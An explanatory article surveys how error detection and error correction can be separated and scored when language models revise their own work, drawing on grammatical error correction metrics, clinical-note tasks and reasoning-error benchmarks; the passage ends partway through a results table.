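# Separating error detection from error correction when language models revise their own work

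## What it means to split revision into finding and fixing

A common way to fix mistakes in a large language model's answer is to ask the model to check and correct it, which researchers call self-correction. The model has to find out whether the answer contains an error, and where, and it has to write something better. A developer can use one prompt for both tasks or split them into separate stages, each with its own prompt and sometimes its own model. This choice may affect how often revision fixes wrong answers and how often it introduces errors into correct ones.

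### A worked example

A bakery bakes 14 trays of 12 rolls. It sells three quarters of the rolls in the morning, packs the rest in bags of six and sells every bag for 3 dollars. How much money do the bags bring in? Suppose a model writes this solution:

1. 14 × 12 = 168 rolls baked.
2. ¾ × 168 = 126 rolls sold in the morning.
3. 168 − 126 = 48 rolls left.
4. 48 ÷ 6 = 8 bags.
5. 8 × 3 = 24 dollars.

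Step 3 is wrong because the bakery has 42 rolls left, not 48. Those 42 rolls fill 7 bags and bring in 21 dollars. Steps 4 and 5 add no new errors, but their results are wrong because they use the 48. A written sequence of steps like this is called a trace, and the steps before the first error, here steps 1 and 2, are called the clean prefix.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) formally defines three tasks. Detection takes a problem and a solution and predicts whether the solution is correct, without having to say where any error lies. Localization takes a wrong solution and names the step *k* where the first error occurs, which is step 3 in this example. Correction takes the problem, the solution and optionally *k*, and produces new text, here by replacing 48 with 42 and recomputing everything after it. It succeeds if the new final answer matches the true one. A model can also reach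 21 dollars without knowing *k*, by solving the whole problem again.

Li counts a solution as wrong when its final answer is wrong. This is easy to score, but it doesn't test whether every step is correct. As Tyen (2024) points out in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, a trace can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. If the model had followed its 48 with "48 ÷ 6 = 7", the two errors would have cancelled and it would have reached the correct answer of 21 dollars. A detector that checks steps should flag that solution, but scoring by final answers alone would count the flag as a mistake.

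In the single-pass version, Li's prompt begins "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors", and the model returns a solution. If the answer is 24 dollars again, the model may have missed the slip, or it may have noticed something odd about step 3 and failed to fix it. If the answer is 21, the model may have found the slip, or it may have ignored the old solution and solved the problem again from scratch. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) build their study around this ambiguity in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*.

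Separate prompts remove some of it. Li's detection prompt calls for a verdict of correct or incorrect, a confidence level and a brief explanation, but not a new solution. The procedure in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) numbers the steps of the trace and has the model return the number of the step with the first critical error, or 0 if the reasoning is correct. Including the 0 option lets a single call both detect and locate an error. On the bakery problem, a good response is 3, and a separate rewriting stage can start from that step.

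Some designs only partly separate finding from fixing. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted the model first to solve the problem, then to review its solution and write feedback, and finally to answer the original question again given that feedback. Reviewing and rewriting happen in separate calls, but the feedback is free prose with no fixed verdict to score, and the model answers the question again whatever the review contains.

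### Counting flags and revisions

Suppose a model solves 100 problems and gets 80 right and 20 wrong. A detector reads all the solutions and flags 25 of them, 15 wrong ones and 10 right ones. Four measures describe its work:

- Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%.
- Recall, the share of real errors that the detector flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%.
- Specificity, the share of correct solutions that it leaves unflagged, is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.
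- The false alarm rate is one minus specificity, here 12.5%.

Precision depends on how common errors are. If the same detector, with the same recall and false alarm rate, checks 95 right solutions and 5 wrong ones, it will raise about 12 false flags for every 4 true ones, and its precision will drop from 60% to 24%.

Next, a rewriter receives the 25 flagged solutions and leaves the other 75 alone. It fixes 8 of the 15 wrong solutions, but it also changes 6 of the 10 right ones to wrong answers. The other 4 stay right.

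| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before revision** | 74 (right stays right) | 6 (right becomes wrong) | 80 |
| **Wrong before revision** | 8 (wrong becomes right) | 12 (wrong stays wrong) | 20 |
| **Total** | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong outputs that revision makes right, here 8 out of 20, or 40%. The harm rate is the share of initially right outputs that revision makes wrong, here 6 out of 80, or 7.5%. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) uses these names, and the title of *Correction and Corruption* (2026) contains the other common pair.

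In a split system, recovery and harm are each the product of two rates. Recovery is recall times the share of correctly flagged solutions that the rewriter fixes, 75% × 8/15 = 40%. Harm is the false alarm rate times the share of falsely flagged solutions that the rewriter breaks, 12.5% × 6/10 = 7.5%. If the rewriter changes only flagged solutions, recovery cannot exceed recall and harm cannot exceed the false alarm rate.

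Accuracy in the example rises from 80% to 82%. The revision could have repaired 2 answers and broken none, or repaired all 20 wrong answers and broken 18 right ones. To tell such cases apart, *Correction and Corruption* requires a paired count, which scores the same items before and after a specified operation using one pass-or-fail rule. The rule can be a match with a reference answer or another test, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. It must score the output both times, and a score for the detector's verdict cannot replace a score for the answer.

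The change in accuracy follows from the two rates and the starting point:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × recovery rate) − (share right at first × harm rate)

For the table this gives 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.075 = 0.02. If a model starts at 95% accuracy and the two rates stay the same, revision fixes 2 answers in every 100 and breaks about 7, so accuracy falls to about 90%. A revision procedure that helps a weak model can therefore hurt a strong one, even if neither rate changes. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* calls this a base-rate effect and describes it as especially relevant for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

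### Where the information comes from

Huang and colleagues use the term intrinsic self-correction for a model revising its own output without outside information. Revision that draws on feedback from a person, another model, a calculator or a search engine is not intrinsic. Both kinds of revision can be done in a single pass or split into steps. For example, a model that judges its work under one prompt and rewrites it under another is still correcting itself intrinsically. A single "check and fix" call with access to a calculator is not intrinsic, even though it happens in one pass.

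Experimenters often supply an oracle, a signal taken from the true answer. An oracle for correctness identifies the wrong outputs, so the system revises only those. Because no right answer goes to the rewriter, the table's cell for "right becomes wrong" stays at zero and accuracy cannot fall. Huang and colleagues object that someone who already has the true answers has little reason to ask a model for them, and that any gains made this way show only what an oracle could achieve.

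Oracles are still useful for testing the parts of a system separately. If a human annotator identifies step 3 as the error and the rewriter still ends at 24 dollars, the rewriter is at fault. This result doesn't show how often a system would find that error on its own.

### Older versions of the distinction

In psychology, the distinction belongs to research on metacognition, the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divide cognition into an object-level, where remembering or learning happens, and a meta-level, which holds a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow back down. They compare the two to listening and speaking on a telephone handset. They argue that control alone provides no information about the object-level, so a system also needs a monitoring component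 that is logically independent of control, even if the two are not always psychologically separate.

Nelson and Narens's distinction between monitoring and control fits detection and correction only loosely. Control in their sense includes starting, continuing and stopping an activity, so it covers the decision whether to revise as well as the rewriting. Their account of how monitoring fails carries over more directly. A person's reports may miss things that are there and add things that are not, which for an error detector would be low recall and false alarms. Nelson and Narens also assume that people act on their monitoring even when it is imperfect. They treat introspective reports as an instrument whose distortions need study, much as a specialist in optics treats a telescope.

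Research on writing arrived at a similar division by watching people revise. Becker's *A Review of Writing Model Research Based on Cognitive Processes* describes a 1983 model by Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia in which writers compare the text on the page with the text they had in mind, diagnose what needs to change, and then make the change. In 1986 Linda Flower, John Hayes and colleagues separated detection from diagnosis. Detection is the sense that something is wrong, while diagnosis puts the problem into a category the writer already knows. Diagnosis provides more than localization, which might place an error in step 3 without identifying it as a subtraction slip.

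A writer who has detected a problem but not diagnosed it can rewrite the passage. Diagnosing the problem lets the writer revise the particular fault instead. Rewriting is harder than it looks on a complex task, because the writer must manage both plans and wording again. Experienced writers use both strategies, and they may also postpone a problem or ignore it. When a text has very many problems, rewriting all of it can take less effort than fixing each one.

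Early spelling software separated finding errors from fixing them for practical reasons. In her 1992 survey, *Techniques for Automatically Correcting Words in Text*, Kukich treated error detection and error correction as distinct tasks and considered correction much harder for misspelled words. The Unix program *spell* looked up every string of a document in a 25,000-word dictionary and listed those it did not find, without trying to correct them. Another tool, *grope*, took one string and gave the user an ordered list of similar dictionary words to choose from.

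Kukich's examples show that either finding or fixing an error can be the hard part. Any dictionary lookup catches "ater", but without context the intended word could be "after", "later", "alter", "water" or "ate". When someone types "form" for "from", the fix is obvious once a reader sees the error, but the lookup misses it because "form" is a word. Catching such errors requires context. Grammar and style checkers addressed part of that problem, and grammatical error correction later became a research field in which researchers score detection and correction separately.

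### Arguments for and against the split

One argument for splitting revision is that finding and fixing errors are separate skills. Tao and colleagues, who trace the idea to the metacognition literature, reason that a model that can generate correct answers may not be able to identify and fix errors in existing ones. Some experiments have also found models that can fix errors they cannot find. If the skills are separate, a developer can improve or replace the weaker stage and keep the other, but if models that are better at one are also better at the other, a second stage may add little besides extra computation.

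The easiest argument to accept for splitting revision is that it improves measurement. If a system corrects 40% of its errors, a developer cannot tell from that figure alone whether the detector missed most of them or the rewriter failed to repair them. Measuring the two steps separately might show that the detector finds 75% of the errors and the rewriter fixes 8 in 15 of those. Separate detection also lets the developer set a threshold, so that the system revises only when the detector is confident it has found an error. Better measurement improves revisions only if someone uses it to change the system.

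Another argument for splitting revision is that it allows smaller edits. A rewriter that knows the error is in step 3 can keep steps 1 and 2 word for word, so it cannot introduce new errors there. In prose, the ideal is a minimal edit, which fixes the error and leaves everything else alone. Changing text that was already acceptable is called overcorrection. If this argument is right, a split system should have a lower harm rate than a single pass by the same model, at a similar recovery rate.

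One objection to splitting revision is that it makes wrong flags more harmful. In a single pass, a model that tentatively marks a correct step as wrong can still recheck it and leave it alone. When a separate stage passes on "step 2 is wrong", the rewriter has in effect been told to change correct text, and if it follows the instruction, it replaces 126 with some other number. *MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials science problems, calls it "false problem identification" when a wrong critique of a correct answer leads to a wrong revision. This can also happen without a split. Whether a split makes it worse depends on whether the rewriter is allowed to reject the flag and whether it does.

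Even when a detector correctly judges that a solution contains an error, it can do harm by giving the wrong location, and a location one step too late can do much more harm than one a step too early. Suppose the detector flags step 4 of the bakery solution. The rewriter then keeps steps 1 to 3, including the incorrect 48, and cannot reach 21 dollars by correctly dividing 48 by 6. If the detector flags step 2 instead, the rewriter regenerates the part that contains the real error, though it also discards a correct step and has one more chance to make a new mistake.

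Other faults aren't in any particular step or sentence. If the model had read "sells three quarters of the rolls" as "sells three quarters of the trays and gives the rest away", every line of arithmetic might be correct, but the solution would answer a different problem. Similarly, a report written for the wrong readers may not contain a single faulty sentence. A system that looks for a bad step or span will either accept such work or patch parts of it when it would be better to start over. Local repair should therefore work best on isolated errors and worst on misread tasks.

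A fair test of these claims has to control for extra computation and better instructions. A separate detector requires additional model calls, and Huang and colleagues insist on comparing self-correction with methods that use the same amount of computation, such as sampling several answers and taking the majority. They also warn that if the review prompt describes the task more fully than the original prompt did, the revised answer may improve merely because the model has received better instructions. The proper comparison in that case is a first attempt made with those same instructions.

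## Scoring detection and correction separately: what grammar correction learned

Researchers in grammatical error correction have long had large sets of texts in which people have marked each error and written a replacement. Most studies of self-correction lack such data. Grammar correction researchers can use it to check both where a system makes changes and what changes it makes. They still had to decide when two edits match and how much worse a bad edit is than a missed error.

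### Three scores for one edit

Dale and Kilgarriff (2011), in *Helping Our Own*, describe an early shared task, a competition in which every team runs its system on the same texts. Six teams tried to correct extracts from published papers on language processing. Copy-editors had already marked 1,057 edits in the test extracts, about one for every 15 words. For each edit they recorded where the faulty text starts and ends and listed one or more acceptable replacements. Every system then received three scores:

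- Detection counts an error as found if the system's edit overlaps the copy-editor's.
- Recognition requires the two edits to start and end at exactly the same points.
- Correction also requires the system's replacement to be one of those on the copy-editor's list.

Detection in this sense already includes some localization, because the edit has to touch the right words. Suppose a learner writes "She is good in chess" and the copy-editor changes "in" to "at". Four possible edits would score as follows:

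| System's edit | Detection | Recognition | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| in → at | yes | yes | yes |
| in → on | yes | yes | no |
| good in → good at | yes | no | no |
| chess → the chess | no | no | no |

The second edit has the right span but the wrong replacement. Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues, in *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems*, count such cases by comparing three versions of the same word: the writer's, the annotator's and the system's. If all three differ, the edit counts as a success for detection but as two failures for correction, a false edit and a missed error. A system that leaves "in" unchanged has only the missed error counted against it, so flagging an error correctly but replacing it wrongly scores worse on correction than making no edit.

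The gap between the scores was large in 2011. One run from the National University of Singapore had an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.177 for detection, 0.162 for recognition and 0.118 for correction. About 45% of its edits touched a real error, but only 29% made an accepted correction, so roughly a third of the edits that touched an error had the wrong boundaries or replacement. The gap also varied by type of error. In its best runs, the University of Illinois team detected 42% of article errors and corrected 35%, which makes sense when there are only a few articles to choose from. The Darmstadt team detected 17% of punctuation errors in one run but never corrected more than 0.5%.

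Some errors have no correction to score, because the copy-editors could tell that a word was missing or a sentence was wrong but not what the writer meant. In those cases they marked the place and left the correction blank. They marked some other changes as optional, and Dale and Kilgarriff computed a second set of scores that gave systems credit for leaving such text alone. This raised the best detection score from 0.277 to 0.366.

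### Matching and classifying edits

The third edit in the table produces a perfect sentence but still fails on correction, because "good in → good at" and "in → at" have different boundaries. Dahlmeier and Ng (2012) found the same problem in the 2011 results, as they report in *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction*. A system had changed "feeds word into" to "feeds a word into". The official script recorded this as an insertion of "a", but the copy-editor had recorded it as "word → a word", so the system got no credit.

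Dahlmeier and Ng's solution, the MaxMatch (M2) scorer, finds the shortest sequences of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the original sentence into the revised one. It can merge neighbouring changes into a longer edit if that edit contains at most two unchanged words. It then picks the description of the revision that shares the most edits with the human annotation. When they rescored the Illinois system this way, its count of valid corrections rose from 141 to 155.

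*The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction* (Ng, Wu and colleagues, 2014) describes a competition that used M2 as its official scorer. Thirteen teams had to correct 28 types of error, from verb tense to unclear meaning, in 50 essays by university students. M2 could also have produced detection and recognition scores, but the organisers ranked the teams only on correction. The ranking therefore didn't show whether a system had missed errors or corrected them wrongly.

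Researchers also had no good way to measure precision for each type of error. The annotators had labelled their own edits by type, but the systems returned plain corrected sentences, so nobody knew whether a false edit involved an article or a verb. *Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) introduced ERRANT, a toolkit that labels system output as well. According to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Qorib and colleagues, 2023), ERRANT aligns a sentence with its corrected version, extracts the edits and uses rules to give each one of 25 main types, based mostly on part of speech and word form. It also records whether the original had a missing, unnecessary or wrong word. Because the same rules process the human corrections and the system's, it no longer matters whether an annotator would have written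 "has eating → was eaten" as one edit or two.

### Why a false edit costs more than a missed error

With P for precision and R for recall, the general formula for an F-score is:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Ng and colleagues switched from F1 to F0.5 in 2014 to emphasize precision twice as much as recall. The choice of β can reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a text contains 10 real errors. System A makes 12 edits, of which 5 are right, and system B makes 4 edits, of which 3 are right.

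| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **System A** | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| **System B** | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A fixes two more errors than B but makes seven false edits, compared with one for B. A scores slightly higher on F1 and much lower on F0.5.

Ng and colleagues justify the change by arguing that users will accept a grammar checker only if its suggestions are highly accurate, and that missing a correction is less bad than suggesting a wrong one. The argument is strongest for language learners. A missed error leaves their text unchanged, but a false edit can damage a good sentence, and they may not know enough to reject it.

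In counts, if a text has G real errors and a system makes E edits, of which C are right, then F0.5 = 1.25 × C / (0.25 × G + E). Each further edit adds 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is more than 0.8 times the current score. System B, with an F0.5 of 0.58, should add an edit only if it is at least 46% likely to be right. Under F1 the break-even point is half the current F1 score, so B should add any edit that is more than 21% likely to be right. F0.5 is therefore stricter than F1, but its threshold depends on the system's current score, and a weak system can improve its F0.5 with edits that are wrong more often than right.

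### What the scores leave out

Correct words far outnumber errors in most text, so a program can have high accuracy without finding any errors. Chodorow and colleagues give the example of a set of learner essays in which 13% of prepositions were wrong. A program that never flags anything would be 87% accurate. Precision and recall avoid that problem, but they can rise without any improvement in skill. If a program flags words at random, its precision equals the share of words that are wrong and its recall equals the share that it flags. With 20% of words wrong and 20% flagged, both are 0.20. With 40% wrong and 30% flagged, precision rises to 0.40 and recall to 0.30, although the program is still flagging at random.

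Cohen's kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is zero in both of those cases. But kappa depends on the number of true negatives, the places where the system rightly did nothing, and that number is partly arbitrary in running text. In "He is fond beer", the system should insert "of" after "fond". Chodorow and colleagues ask whether the other gaps between words count as places where it correctly inserted no preposition. When they add 100 such easy cases to an example with 100 others, kappa rises from 0 to 0.21 although the system has done nothing new. They recommend that researchers publish all four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and explain what they counted as a case.

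The human annotators also often disagreed. Two native speakers independently marked the CoNLL-2014 essays, one making 2,397 edits and the other 3,331. Their kappa for which words needed correcting was 0.43, usually described as moderate agreement. When Ng and colleagues treated one annotator as a system and scored that person's edits against the other's, F0.5 was 0.45 in one direction and 0.39 in the other. The choice of annotator could also change a team's result. In the most extreme case, the few edits from the University of Franche-Comté had a precision of 28% against one annotator and 70% against the other.

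Some of this disagreement arises because a sentence can be corrected in many ways. After the competition, three teams proposed additional corrections, which the annotators reviewed. Counting the approved ones raised every team's F0.5, and the joint team from Columbia and Illinois went from 0.37 to 0.46 with the same output. Teams that submit alternatives benefit most, so Ng and colleagues advise later researchers to exclude these alternatives when comparing systems. This makes comparisons fairer, but many good corrections then don't match any reference correction.

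A shortage of reference corrections favors systems that make fewer edits. A system with an F0.5 of 0.70 raises its expected score only by making edits that have more than a 56% chance of matching a reference. If it finds a definite error and has a correction that any reader would accept, but that has only a 50% chance of matching a reference, making the correction lowers the expected score. A developer who tunes the system for F0.5 will tend to suppress such edits, which raises the score but leaves more errors in the text.

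None of these scores directly compares the revised text with the original. Felice and Briscoe (2015), in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, point out that a system which makes no edits and a system which makes only bad ones both have an F-score of zero. They propose the I-measure, for improvement, which begins with a weighted accuracy over words:

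weighted accuracy = (2 × TP + TN) / (2 × TP + 2 × FP + TN + FN)

Here TP is the number of errors fixed, FP the number of correct words spoiled, TN the number of correct words left alone, and FN the number of errors left in place. The full formula adjusts for errors that are flagged correctly but replaced wrongly, which would otherwise count twice. The I-measure compares the result with the weighted accuracy of the untouched text. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no improvement.

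One of their examples has ten words, four of them wrong, so leaving the text unchanged gives a weighted accuracy of 0.60. A system that corrects one error and makes one correct word wrong has an F0.5 of 0.42 and a weighted accuracy of 0.58, slightly worse than making no changes. A second system corrects all four errors but makes all six correct words wrong. Its F0.5 is higher, at 0.45, even though the text now has six wrong words instead of four. Its weighted accuracy is only 0.40.

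Felice and Briscoe then rescored 12 of the CoNLL-2014 systems on 711 sentences. Only the Franche-Comté system, which had finished eleventh of thirteen in the official ranking, scored higher than the untouched text. It corrected 19 words and spoiled 7. The University of Cambridge system, which had won on the original annotations, corrected 386 words but made 641 false changes and scored below the untouched text. The break-even rule helps explain this, because at the winning F0.5 score of 0.37, any edit with more than a 30% chance of being right raises the expected score.

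The I-measure still counts every change that matches no reference as damage, so it cannot show whether eleven systems made the essays worse to read. Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues had people judge the systems' output in *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics*, and found that neither M2 nor the I-measure ranked the systems much as the human judges did. Comparing a system's output with the untouched text is still valuable, and it does not depend on the I-measure's formula.

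### How language models score

Language models have the opposite weakness to the Franche-Comté system. They find many errors but also change a lot of other text. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models on BEA-2019, a benchmark of mostly learner writing that uses ERRANT and F0.5. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1-Pro, a cheaper model from each of those three companies, and the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. The plainest prompt asked the model to fix all grammar and spelling errors in a sentence, or to copy the sentence if there were none. With this prompt, recall was high but precision was often below 45%, so more than half of the edits matched nothing in the reference.

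A second prompt asked for minimal, precise edits and ruled out paraphrasing and changes of style. On the development set, Qwen3-8B's precision rose from 45% to 56%, while its recall fell from 47% to 28%. All seven models lost 6 to 22 points of recall because the prompt suppressed many needed corrections along with the unwanted ones. F0.5 still improved by 1.1 to 10.9 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) for every model except Claude Opus 4.6, where it hardly changed.

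Eight worked examples in the prompt recovered part of the lost recall for six of the models. Karpo and Chernodub also tried listing the 25 ERRANT error types as the only permitted reasons for an edit. Adding this list to the examples helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro but not the other five. They also tried sending many unrelated sentences in one request. Qwen3-8B left 81% of sentences unchanged when given 120 at once, up from 44% when given one at a time. Precision rose and recall fell, as with the minimal-edit instruction. Karpo and Chernodub suspect that a longer input leaves the model too little attention for stylistic polishing, but they did not test this.

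Gemini 3.1-Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3 on the BEA-2019 test set when given examples, batches of sentences and a prompt refined on development data. The best single model trained specifically for the task scored 78.7. Gemini's precision was 82%, which implies a recall of about 66% at that F0.5, so even this system left about a third of the marked errors uncorrected. The same setup scored 67.1 on the CoNLL-2014 essays. These essays and part of the BEA data have been public for years and may have been in the models' training data.

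An AI agent refined the prompts by proposing one change at a time, and a change was kept only if it raised F0.5 on the development set. For the three commercial models used in tuning, most of the proposals aimed at catching more errors did not raise F0.5, and the rules that were kept were mostly about what to leave unchanged. The prompt refined for Gemini was so restrictive that Qwen3-8B's recall fell to 7% with the same prompt.

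Precision can improve without lowering recall. *Encode Errors* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the open model Llama 3.1 8B worked examples chosen for each sentence, using the model's internal activations to find examples with similar errors. Replacing random examples with these raised precision on BEA-2019 from 44% to 56% and recall from 63% to 67%. The chosen examples helped the model tell errors from acceptable text, whereas a general instruction to edit less mostly makes it more cautious.

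Training can also teach a model to leave correct text alone. Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025), in *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, first trained Google's Gemma 2 model only on sentences with errors, which gave a precision of 61%. Adding the error-free sentences from the same data raised precision to 69%. They then also added each corrected sentence as an example that needed no change, which raised it to 71%. Recall fell from 59% to 53% over the three versions. Developers of earlier neural systems had often removed error-free sentences from the training data because those systems made too few corrections.

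### Whether the extra edits are wrong

An edit that matches no reference may introduce an error, polish a sentence that was acceptable, or repair a real error in a way the annotator did not choose. Precision counts all three as false positives. The first is harmful under any standard. The second is overcorrection if the task calls for minimal edits, and the third is a good correction.

The survey by Bryant and colleagues gives the example "I want explain to you some interesting part from my experience". A minimal correction is "I want to explain to you some interesting parts of my experience", and a fluent one is "I want to tell you about some interesting parts of my experience". The fluent version reads better, and the survey calls fluent corrections the more desirable outcome. But a teacher may want students to see that they left out "to", which is harder to notice when "explain" has also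 been replaced.

The number of references noticeably affects how such edits score. BEA-2019 has one reference correction for each development sentence and five for each test sentence. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the prompt refined for it, scored 59.5 on the development set and 74.6 on the test set. The sentences and batch size also differed, but the additional references probably account for much of the gap, because many edits counted as wrong against one annotator's correction would presumably match another's.

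Reference corrections can also be wrong. Staruch and colleagues asked a Llama model to tidy the spacing in three sets of reference corrections and found that it also changed something else in 6 to 8% of them. They checked samples by hand, judged most of those changes necessary, and estimated that at least 5 to 6% of the reference corrections still contained errors. A system that fixes one of these errors gets a lower precision score.

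Low precision under a plain prompt is therefore good evidence that language models change more than a minimal-edit annotator would, but weak evidence that they damage the text. Measuring the damage would require someone to read the unmatched edits and separate the harmful ones from the harmless ones, and Karpo and Chernodub did no human evaluation. Their automatic fluency score is some evidence against damage, because it was highest when the models corrected one sentence at a time, which is also when they edited most, and it fell as the batches grew.

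### Three stages in clinical notes

The MEDIQA-CORR 2024 shared task applied similar stages to medical errors in clinical notes. *PromptMind Team at MEDIQA-CORR 2024* (Gundabathula and Kolar, 2024) explains that a system had to determine whether a note contained an error, give the number of the faulty sentence and write a corrected version. The first two tasks were scored by accuracy, with the sentence number set to −1 for a note without errors. The third score averaged three automatic measures of how closely the new sentence resembled the reference.

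About half of the 925 test notes contained an error, so flagging every note would have been 51% accurate. GPT-4 reached 62% on detection and 56% on locating the sentence, so some of its correct flags pointed to the wrong sentence. For their final system, Gundabathula and Kolar accepted an error only if at least three of four GPT-4 responses agreed on it and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer. This raised detection to 64% and location to 62%. When they required all four GPT-4 responses to agree, both figures fell but the correction score rose from 0.75 to 0.79. A single overall score would not have shown this trade-off. Gundabathula and Kolar used one prompt for all three tasks, so separate scores do not require separate stages.

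The correction score is also hard to interpret because one of its three components measures how many words two sentences share. A ten-word sentence that names the wrong drug still shares nine words with the correct version, so it scores 0.9 on that component without any correction, even though the wrong word may be the only one that matters medically. GPT-4 lost points for wordy corrections, and the team chose among candidate sentences by picking the one closest to the original.

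### What carries over to self-revision

When language models revise their own work, evaluators can still compare the result with the untouched text, by making a paired count of answers before and after revision, and can still score detection and correction separately. The 4-to-1 weighting in F0.5, where a false edit adds four times as much to the denominator as a missed error, is less general because it reflects a judgement about people who use grammar checkers. For other work, a developer can report recovery and harm rates side by side and decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

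Mathematics does not have the shortage of references. The answer to the bakery problem from the previous section is 21 dollars however the model words its solution, so a scorer can ignore the wording. When a model correctly flags an error but fixes it wrongly, grammar scoring counts both a false edit and a missed error, while a count of final answers treats it only as a wrong answer that stayed wrong.

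Counting edits works less well for reasoning because one mistake can carry into later steps. In the bakery solution, a scorer that counts edits would count three errors when the model made only one mistake, and it would give partial credit to a revision that fixed step 3 but still ended at 24 dollars. Grammar correction has smaller versions of this problem. In "Social network plays a role", an example from Ng and colleagues, changing "network" to "networks" requires changing "plays" to "play". A system that checks agreement before it checks nouns will miss the second change.

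A factual error may have no minimal edit. If a biography gives a wrong date of birth and the model does not know the right one, it could delete the date, replace it with a rough period or say that the date is uncertain. The best choice depends on what the reader needs. If the biography describes a different person with the same name, almost every sentence has to change, and a score that favours small edits would penalise the only revision that helps.

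## Finding the error: ways to detect and locate mistakes

A detector has to find mistakes in a language model's answer without an annotator marking them. The simplest detector is a second prompt to a language model. Developers can also compare the answer with a corrected version, train a small model to detect mistakes, or read signals from inside the model that wrote the answer.

### Asking a model to find the mistake

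*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested error finding separately from correction. Its dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 reasoning traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five tasks: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, multistep arithmetic, and closing nested brackets (the "Dyck languages" task). A label on each trace gives the first wrong step or shows there is none.

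A program labelled most of the bracket traces. For the other tasks, at least three people without special expertise read each trace and stopped at the first wrong step. Their agreement was between 0.979 and 0.998, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a careful reader can easily see the mistakes.

Tyen and colleagues gave the models three worked examples and tried three kinds of prompt:

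- The model reads the whole trace and names the first wrong step, or answers that there is none.
- The model reads the trace up to one step and answers yes or no to whether that step is correct. It does this for every step.
- The model does the same, but reasons in writing about each step before it answers.

With the second and third prompts, the first "no" marks the location of the mistake. A response counted as correct only if it named the exact step or rightly reported no mistake. GPT-4 had the best overall accuracy, 52.87%, when it answered only yes or no for each step. It reached 39.80% when asked about the whole trace and 43.40% when it wrote out its reasoning. With the reasoning prompt, it scored 91% on tracking objects but only 10% on working out an order.

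More checks also brought more false alarms. Accuracy on traces without mistakes fell considerably from the first prompt to the third, and Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra call gives the model another chance to flag something. If each check independently had a 5% chance of rejecting a correct step, a 5-step trace without mistakes would get at least one false flag 23% of the time. A 24-step trace, about the average length for the bracket task, would get one 71% of the time. The overall scores reflect little of this problem, because 85% of the traces chosen for most tasks ended in a wrong answer.

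Whether a model reported a mistake was also a poor predictor of whether the final answer was wrong. Tyen and colleagues measured this with an F1 score averaged over both verdicts, and calling every answer wrong would score 78. GPT-4 beat that baseline on two of the five tasks with the whole-trace prompt and on four with the yes-or-no prompt, by at most 8 points.

### What newer models find

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, now outperform most of these results. When von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) reran BIG-Bench Mistake in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, OpenAI's o3 found the mistake's exact location in 64 to 92% of traces, depending on the task. The table compares its accuracy with GPT-4's older results, in percent.

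| Task | GPT-4, whole trace | GPT-4, yes or no per step | GPT-4, reasoning per step | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Word sorting** | 35 | 44 | 34 | 64 |
| **Tracking objects** | 62 | 65 | 91 | 92 |
| **Logical deduction** | 41 | 68 | 10 | 83 |
| **Arithmetic** | 44 | 43 | 41 | 91 |
| **Brackets** | 17 | 44 | 41 | 89 |

Much smaller reasoning models also did well. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 14 billion parameters, matched o3 on arithmetic and object tracking. But reasoning didn't help equally on every task. The thinking version of Qwen3-30B scored 51% on word sorting, against 3% for the ordinary version, while both scored 76% on arithmetic. These tasks are artificial and their labels have been public for years, so high scores on them are weak evidence of performance on harder work.

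ProcessBench is a more demanding test. *NCV* (2025) describes it as 3,400 mathematical solutions, from school problems to olympiad level. Human experts marked the first wrong step in each solution or confirmed that there was none. The benchmark's main score is also called F1, but unlike the F1 used in grammar correction, it is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, so a model that never flags an error scores zero. One is accuracy on faulty solutions, where the model must name the first wrong step, and the other is accuracy on sound solutions, where it must report no error.

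*LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this test to science and logic with 3,595 solutions from 15 language models. Three annotators marked each solution and then answered one another's objections. Sun and colleagues tested general language models and process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. The table gives F1 scores with the models' thinking mode off and on.

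| Model | ProcessBench, off | ProcessBench, on | LSR-Ben, off | LSR-Ben, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 83.4 | 84.4 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
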